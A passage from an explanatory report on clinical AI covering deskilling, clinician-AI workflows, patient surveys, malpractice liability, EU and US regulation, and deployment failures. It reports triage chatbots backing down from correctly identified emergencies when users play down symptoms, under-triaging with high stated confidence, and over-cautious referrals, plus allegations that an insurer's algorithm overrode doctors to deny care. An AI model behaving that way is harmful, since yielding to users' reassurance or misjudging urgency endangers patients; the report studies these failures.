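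The study was not randomized, and the fall may have causes other than a loss of skill. The centers did many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed. Patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that adjusting for age and sex doesn't capture.

The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomized trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so something else about the patients or the workload had probably changed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have watched the screen less actively once they got used to highlights, and that habit would be easier to reverse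 than a loss of skill.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 88% of respondents were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more concerned.

### Having the clinician judge first

One response is to hide the AI's answer until the clinician has recorded their own. All seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) used this order. Researchers can then compare the clinician's first and final answers to count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

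It is less clear that judging a case before seeing the AI's prediction improves the final answer. In one part of the Agarwal experiment, 35 radiologists read every X-ray first without the AI's prediction and then with it. Across the whole experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. A clinician who has already written down an answer can still misjudge how much new information the AI adds.

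*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) avoids the problem by having a clinician and the AI judge each case independently, so no one has to combine the two judgments. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second clinician breaks the tie. In the 1,000-case example at the start of this report, they disagreed on 120 cases. If the second clinician got three-quarters of those right, the total would be 930 correct from 1,120 clinician readings, compared with 900 from a single clinician's 1,000 readings, so the method would improve accuracy but save no time.

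### Showing advice only where it helps

A hospital could also show the AI's prediction only when it is likely to improve the decision. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that advice must be personalized to benefit experts reliably, which fits the differences Martin found between radiologists. The simplest approach would be to hide predictions when the AI is unsure, since those predictions did harm in the Agarwal experiment.

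The gain may not carry over in full. Clinicians would soon learn that a missing prediction means the AI is unsure, so hiding the output would be much like telling them that the AI had deferred. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. In those cases, showing the prediction makes sense mainly where the law or the hospital requires a human decision.

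### Staying silent unless something looks wrong

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a third approach. Its AI Consult tool runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's electronic record, and uses a language model to check the entries at several points. It shows a green mark if there is no concern, a yellow one for a possible concern, and a red one for a safety problem. Clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow alert but must look at a red one before continuing, and they make every decision themselves.

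*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests that they were learning from it, whereas the colonoscopy study seemed to find the opposite.

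The design probably helped, because clinicians are less likely to dismiss alerts by habit when a tool interrupts them only for serious problems. But the clinics also coached staff and tracked how often they left red alerts unresolved, and the tool had a weaker effect on behavior before the clinics did this. The study has other limits. Reviewers judged care from the written record, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, with no statistically significant difference. Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the model, ran the study together.

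When a tool rarely raises alerts, clinicians can also misread the absence of one. They may take a green mark as approval of the whole plan, when it means only that the model detected no problem. PRAIM's "normal" tag seems to carry a similar risk, since radiologists spent little time reading the mammograms that received it.

### What patients say they will accept

Patients seem to judge these systems largely by whether a human can step in. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes a Gallup poll published in November 2026 in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. Providers had expected patients to be less open to this. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey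 Finds*, reports that patients were also more comfortable with it than doctors were.

*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of the 3,488 US adults Pew surveyed in June 2026 said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. The wording probably explains much of why this result looks more negative than Gallup's. A provider who "relies on" AI sounds like one who has stopped checking it, whereas Gallup's question described a clinician who could overrule it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) likewise finds that people accept AI for many tasks but generally want human review. About half (47%) expect AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expect it to make it better.

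A clinician's ability to override the AI, the condition in Gallup's question, protects patients less than it seems to. The clinician may not review the AI's decision, or may review it and miss the error, as physicians in the planted-error trial often did. Patients have good reason to trust this oversight only if the hospital has measured how often its clinicians catch the AI's mistakes, and patients have no way of knowing whether it has.

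Many patients don't know when to ask about AI in their care. Pew Research Center found that nearly half of adults were unsure whether their providers had used it. Sixty-three percent wanted more say over its use, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Acceptance may also be falling. HealthDay (2026) reports that in polls for Ohio State University's medical center, the share of Americans open to AI in their care dropped from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

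People's stated trust in AI is also a poor guide to their behavior. In late 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults and found that only 4% of those who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. Yet the results imply that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI this way.

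## Who is accountable for the decision

Suppose an AI calls a chest X-ray normal and misses a small lung tumor. A doctor finds the tumor 18 months later, when treatment is much less likely to work. Asking who is accountable for the error may mean asking who could have prevented it, who had the authority to decide, or who has to pay. These can be different people, and who they are depends on how the hospital has arranged the work.

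### One missed tumor in four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who could have caught the tumor | Who had authority over the result | Likely target of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The radiologist, who read the film next to the AI's finding | The radiologist | The radiologist and their employer |
| Sign-off | The radiologist, who approved the AI's draft | The radiologist | The radiologist and their employer |
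| Deferral, if the AI kept the film | Nobody, once the AI had cleared it | The hospital, which let the AI decide such films | The hospital and the developer |
| Audit | An auditor, if the film was in the sample | The hospital, which let the results go out unchecked | The hospital and the developer |

The first two rows may differ in practice, though they look the same on paper, because physicians who review AI output often miss its errors. A radiologist who signs off may therefore have much less power to prevent the harm than their authority suggests.

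When a tumor is missed under a deferral system, accountability depends partly on whether the system passed the film to a radiologist. If it did and the radiologist missed the tumor, the case is close to an ordinary missed finding. If the AI kept the film, no clinician made the decision, and an audit of 5% of the films would have only a 1 in 20 chance of including that film.

A regulator could have demanded better evidence before allowing the product, but regulators rarely compensate patients. Utah's agreement not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic applies only to what the state will do and is separate from any claim a patient might bring.

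### What the profession says

In the US, the Federation of State Medical Boards' policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm.

Under the policy, a physician who follows the AI must be able to explain why. Acting on a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who overrides the AI should document the reason and be ready to defend it. If the model is too complex for anyone to explain, the physician must still give a "reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output.

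State medical boards license people and have no power over software, so they can enforce only rules about physicians. The Federation of State Medical Boards' policy says that scrutiny of the physician should increase as a tool comes closer to practicing medicine. This matches the risk to patients, but the tools closest to practicing medicine also leave the physician the least to do. The federation also recommends that hospitals give physicians performance reports on each tool and review the tools regularly.

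The American Medical Association is less specific about blame. Its framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology. The association accepts that individual tasks will change and wants physicians to help decide which ones technology can safely support. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026) more bluntly, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that "physicians have to be in the loop." The framework doesn't specify who should pay when a physician misses the AI's mistake.

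*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarizes an October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and the technically correct answer may not suit someone with several illnesses or unusual goals. A doctor who departs from that answer has to answer for the result. Parsons and Rodman think this accountability changes the decision itself, because people who are responsible for an outcome weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

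They add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. Many sign-off systems would probably fail this condition. A physician who approves one AI draft after another with hardly a glance has a stake in the outcome but isn't reasoning about the decisions. Their argument also applies less to the missed tumor, which is an error of diagnosis.

### Blame without control

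Ashoo objects that boards hold physicians responsible for outputs they may be unable to verify. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this, because the model also generates the explanation, which may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a similar commentary, whose authors call the physician's position "no-win". One of them, Christopher Myers, compares it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. They want hospitals to provide training, feedback and support instead of leaving the problem to individual physicians.

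The best reply is that physicians are already responsible for how they use tools they can't inspect. Few could check the chemistry behind a blood test, but they can know how often it is wrong and recognize a result that doesn't fit the patient. Somebody also has to be responsible for noticing when a patient is unlike those the developer tested the AI on. These are good reasons to hold physicians responsible for deciding when to rely on an AI, but only if they have its error rates and time to think. These reasons don't justify blaming physicians for an error that no competent reviewer would have caught.

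Other critics think the required human review is itself a problem. Owens describes an August 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel. The piece argues that AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five kinds of task, from taking a history to managing chronic disease, and predicts that better-than-human autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. Keeping a human in the loop could then make care worse. Agarwal and colleagues' results give this some support, since radiologists who saw the AI's confident negative predictions did worse than the AI alone.

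Part of the reply is that an AI can be better on average but worse for some patients, as the UK mammography model was for women over 70, and that few studies compare clinicians with autonomous AI on the outcomes patients care about. Parsons and Rodman would add that prescribing and managing chronic disease, two of the five tasks, involve choices with no single correct answer.

A human can be accountable for a system's decisions without reviewing every case, but both sides tend to treat accountability and review as the same thing. A hospital could let software clear normal X-rays alone and still name as accountable the people who chose the threshold, watch the results and can switch the system off. Responsibility for the missed tumor would then fall on people who had some control over the error. This arrangement would be less suitable for a decision about risky surgery, where somebody needs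 to talk to the patient.

Regulators could also license the software. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025) discusses a proposal by Bressman and colleagues to license clinical AI in the way advanced practitioners are licensed. In August 2026, an FDA discussion paper considered assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians. A license could limit what the software may do, and a regulator could revoke it. But the threat of losing a license doesn't deter software, and software has no money, so its maker or the hospital would still have to pay for mistakes.

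### What mock jurors decide

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers test invented ones on members of the public. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what participants heard about an AI:

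| What participants heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its error rate was given | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

(The error rate was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong.)

The radiologist missed the same bleed each time. Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when an AI had found it. An AI that also missed it helped the defense, especially when jurors knew how often the AI missed bleeds. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right unless told otherwise.

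*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment in which the same group tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms whose brain scan the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, and the result was permanent brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

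Calculated from the counts, the gap is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. That is large for a change that made no difference to the patient. Jurors seem to have rewarded visible effort, or perhaps an independent first opinion. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off, because reading twice takes longer. Reading twice might not improve diagnosis either, since Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk this way without making patients any safer.

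Decisions about treatment produced a different pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested legal scholars' prediction that physicians would avoid unusual AI recommendations for fear of being sued. In the experiment, 2,000 US adults judged a physician whose decision had harmed a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany. It included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US juries weigh competing experts hired by each side.

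In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer comes to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had either followed or overridden it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision:

| Physician's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
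|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Overrode the AI, nonstandard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Followed the AI, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrode the AI, standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave their lowest ratings to the physician who departed from both the AI and standard care. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, physicians who followed it and physicians who overrode it received about the same ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but their test was lenient. It allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71-point penalty they found for US adults in the second row. The confidence interval is more convincing, and suggests that US adults rate a physician who follows nonstandard advice at most about 0.14 points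 lower than one who overrides it.

Participants judged a single hypothetical cancer case in 2023 and 2024, without lawyers or deliberation. The 248 German physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may not resemble court-appointed experts. Still, the results don't support the idea that malpractice law deters physicians from using AI advice.

### The bind, and which way it pulls

A board can ask a physician who followed a wrong recommendation from the software why they didn't use their own judgment. If the physician overrides a correct recommendation, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that the software had found the problem.

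In the experiments, however, agreeing with the AI was usually legally safer than disagreeing, and disagreeing was riskiest when the AI was right. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm gets no credit in court, because no injured patient sues. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. The result for patients is unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety. Liability may therefore reinforce automation bias in the people hospitals rely on to catch the AI's errors.

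Deferral could create a version of this problem that none of these experiments tested. When ChestLink passes a film to a radiologist, it means only that the system could not clear the film with high confidence. A lawyer could easily present this to a jury as a warning that the radiologist ignored. By analogy with Bernstein's results, telling jurors what share of deferred films turn out to be normal would probably help the defense.

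### European law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

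Article 14 of the Act requires separate human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A system like Vara's autonomous triage could therefore comply if trained staff monitor it and can return every exam to radiologists.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, from the original deadline of August 2, 2027 given in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. One reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), is that the technical standards were late. As of October 2026, only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems had been published.

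The rules could also change before they take effect. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), Health Action International campaigned against a proposal to move medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements, warning that they would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties. The final amendment kept the requirements for medical devices but not for machinery, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). But a separate revision of EU device law would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

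Compensation rules are changing sooner, as the new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) explains that the directive extends liability to software and AI and lets people claim for psychological harm. Germany's version removes the previous cap on liability, according to Pinsent Masons.

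Although developers are liable regardless of fault, the patient still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive makes this easier by requiring manufacturers to disclose evidence and by letting courts presume some points. If a developer accurately states that its software misses 1% of tumors, a single miss is weak evidence of a defect, but a pattern of misses on one type of X-ray machine would be much stronger evidence.

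Updating a clinical AI system can change which law applies to it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification brings them under the new directive. A developer that retrains an old model on clinicians' corrections might be making a substantial modification. A hospital that changes a model might also be liable, because those who can be liable include "any person who substantially modifies a product outside of the manufacturer's control", as quoted in Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition*. It is uncertain whether adding a deferral rule to a locked model counts as a substantial modification, so a hospital that wants to build something like CoDoC should ask its lawyers before using it on patients.

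The directive covers products, not medical care. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent.

### Which software escapes US device review

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA explained its current reading of that law in guidance from January 2026. Exempt software must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must use ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record, and make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

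The FDA's 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that reads X-rays or mammograms still needs FDA review. Some other software is exempt because a clinician can check its reasoning, but Ashoo doubts that clinicians are able to do this. If a physician doesn't check an exempt product's reasoning, the product may affect a patient without anyone outside the company having examined it. The exemption doesn't protect that physician from a malpractice claim.

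### Records that make responsibility traceable

Suppose the AI in the opening example gave the X-ray a score of 0.04. The hospital used to send every film that scored 0.03 or more to a radiologist, but two months earlier a manager had raised the threshold to 0.05 to reduce the backlog. Under the old threshold, a radiologist would have read the film. A record of the change lets investigators ask who approved it and what evidence they had, rather than treat the error as an unlucky miss by the software.

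To make this kind of tracing possible, a deferral system would have to record for each case:

- the versions of the predictor and deferral rule, and the threshold in force
- the data the model received, its score, and whether it kept or deferred the case
- which clinician received a deferred case, when, and what the screen showed about the AI's output
- the clinician's answer before and after seeing that output, and the reason for any override
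- what later happened to the patient

The hospital also needs a log of who changed each setting and who was responsible for monitoring the system each day. Cases that the AI handled alone need the most complete records, because there is no clinician to ask about them. For a double reading, the system has to store the time of the radiologist's first answer, or the radiologist can't prove that they gave it without the AI's help.

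Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but hospitals will generally have to keep those logs for only six months. That is too short for cancer screening, where a missed tumor may take two years or more to appear. The new liability directive generally allows claims for ten years after a product goes on the market, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to emerge. Hospitals would therefore be wise to keep the logs much longer than required.

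The FSMB wants developers to design tools that medical boards can audit. US hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists the recommendations, which include testing tools on local data and reporting AI safety events confidentially to independent bodies. Confidentiality should encourage staff to report mistakes, but de-identified reports do little to help patients learn what went wrong in their own case, so hospitals also need records of individual cases.

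## Reported failures and their causes

A clinical AI can defer too many or too few patients to clinicians. Deferral can also fail for reasons outside the deferral rule: the model may have learned from misleading records, staff may lack the authority to disagree with it, or it may go unchecked after launch.

### Too many referrals in Thai eye clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) found that nurses in Thai screening clinics first assessed photos of patients' eyes themselves, with varying skill, then sent them to an ophthalmologist, who could take weeks to reply. Google's AI was supposed to grade each photo within minutes, so that mainly patients with signs of disease would need a specialist.

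The system also had a quality check that worked as a deferral rule. If a photo was too dark or blurred to grade with confidence, the system rejected it and the patient had to see a specialist. Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 photos it received in the first six months, often because nurses had taken them in rooms they couldn't darken properly. With one photo per eye, that could affect from a fifth to two-fifths of patients, depending on how often both of a patient's photos failed.

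A rejected photo could mean a lost day's work and a long trip for the patient, even if the nurse could see no disease in it. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. In learning-to-defer terms, the system treated the cost of a referral, *c*, as close to zero, although it was high for these patients.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google described a change to the study's protocol under which an eye specialist would review each rejected photo together with the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. This made referrals more selective without changing the model. Beede also told NZ Optics, in *Adding a human perspective to AI*, that developers should evaluate such systems in real clinics before deploying them widely.

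Later results from the Thai program were better. In 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 7,651 patients at nine clinics. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the retina specialists who checked its work. The clinics still referred 31.5% of patients, whether for disease, poor vision or ungradable photos, so the system's accuracy on sight-threatening disease doesn't show that unnecessary trips had stopped.

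### Chatbots that sent too few emergencies to the hospital

A consumer chatbot has to recognize when a user needs a clinician, and there may be no professional watching to catch a mistake. In early 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this ability in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and three physicians independently judged how urgent each one was. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

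ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. It was too cautious in 65% of responses to cases that needed only rest at home, typically telling these patients to make a doctor's appointment. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it sent none of them to an emergency room. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions but missed some cases of early respiratory failure and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

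The 52% figure is based on very few cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies by the study's own labels. The 52% is 33 of the 64 responses to those four cases, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. A physician who reviewed the cases for them disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department immediately.

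They also object to the format. The original prompts required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six other leading models in four formats. For the four emergencies, the results were:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers scored as not urgent enough |
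|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer that counted as a miss recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if these were high or the patient couldn't check. This advice counted as C, a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

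So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues haven't shown that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they tested other models and the asthma case without measurements scored badly in every format. Conditional advice can also confuse people. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients on when to seek care, warns that a response can contain the right medical content but still send mixed signals about what to do.

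OpenAI also disputed the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The company also said that only a limited number of people could use the product and that it was still improving the model's safety before a wider release.

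In longer conversations, however, chatbots can back down after correctly identifying an emergency. *SIM-UT* (2026) evaluated triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model, over more than 5,000 conversation turns with simulated users. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies at first, including bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the user made light of the symptoms, for example by saying that the bleeding had "basically stopped", they closed the conversation without further action.

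The same weakness appeared in the ChatGPT Health test, even in single messages. When someone in the case minimized the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly 12 times as high. This weakness is more worrying than the 52% figure because it appeared in two quite different tests and because frightened or busy people often play down their symptoms.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 trials with psychiatric emergencies (5.5%) and gave a high confidence rating in all 23. Deferring to a clinician only when the model's stated confidence is low would probably not catch such errors.

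### A sepsis alert that learned from doctors' suspicions

The Epic sepsis model is named after the company whose electronic records many US hospitals use. It repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts a clinician when the score is high enough. The clinician makes every decision, but the alert is useful only if it comes before they notice the problem themselves.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

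Part of the gap came from timing. The model's inputs included clinicians' own orders, such as antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Suppose a worthless model gives every patient the same score until a doctor orders antibiotics, then raises it. Doctors order them for 80% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If we pick one patient from each group at random, there are three possibilities:

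- Only the patient with sepsis has an order (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%), so the model ranks the pair correctly.
- Both or neither have one (8% + 18% = 26%), so the scores tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half right.
- Only the patient without sepsis has one (2%), so the model ranks the pair wrongly.

The AUROC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, which looks excellent, but it falls to 0.50 if we count only scores from before the order, because those scores are all the same. The model is detecting the doctor's suspicion from the order, so its score gives the doctor no new information.

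The real model showed a similar pattern. In a 2024 analysis of more than 77,000 hospital stays, University of Michigan researchers found that its AUROC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance using only scores from before clinicians began to act on a suspected infection.

The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a study described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good alert would be especially valuable at these hospitals.

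Epic objected that the 2021 study didn't reflect the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. One of the Michigan researchers replied, in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Using billing codes as the label was a separate mistake from using doctors' orders as inputs.

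Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. It relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the right problems, but a hospital should still test the new version only on scores from before treatment. Otherwise, cases that doctors found first would count as the model's successes, even if the model was trained locally.

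### When staff may not be free to disagree

nH Predict, an algorithm from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, for example in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth has used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US government's insurance for older people. In principle, this is an advisory arrangement, in which the algorithm supplies an estimate and people decide what the insurer will cover.

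The families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the estimates to override doctors and wrongly deny care. Their complaint puts the tool's error rate at 90% because patients who appealed a denial usually won, but it also states that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Even if both numbers are right, the 90% figure is weak evidence about denials that weren't appealed, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

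According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported on internal documents in which managers told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. For a projected 20-day stay, that is about five hours, so staff had almost no discretion if managers applied the target to each patient. If the target was an average over many patients, staff could still have departed from the estimate when they had a reason.

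In its defense, UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict only as a guide, not to make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

So far, no court has ruled that the algorithm wrongly denied anyone care. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Those two claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its promises to members, not whether the algorithm was accurate.

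In March 2026, another judge ordered the company to hand over all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). This order doesn't decide the merits either (HMP Global, *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers*, 2026), but it lets the plaintiffs investigate whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to replace physicians' judgment.

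By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine. This doctrine can prevent courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs, who argue that members overpaid for their insurance, replied in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the deadline to amend had passed more than a year earlier.

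The evidence about denials in general is firmer. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though this doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise. Also in 2024, Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

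### Oversight that stops after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The review proposed a six-point checklist for governing such systems from design through maintenance.

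Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes too far. Penda Health, for example, continued oversight in Nairobi through coaching and alert tracking. A study may also leave out oversight that existed, particularly if it was mainly about accuracy. If the studies were a random sample, finding no formal oversight in twelve of them would still be compatible with formal oversight in up to about 22% of such reports, by the calculation used earlier for the Beth Israel chats.

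*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a synthesis, finds that governance after launch exists but is incompletely specified and unevenly applied, with little mature evidence from routine care. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports similar gaps. About a quarter of hospitals in its survey were using AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

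Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model by the time the Michigan researchers published their test of it, and any of those hospitals could have run a similar test on its own records.

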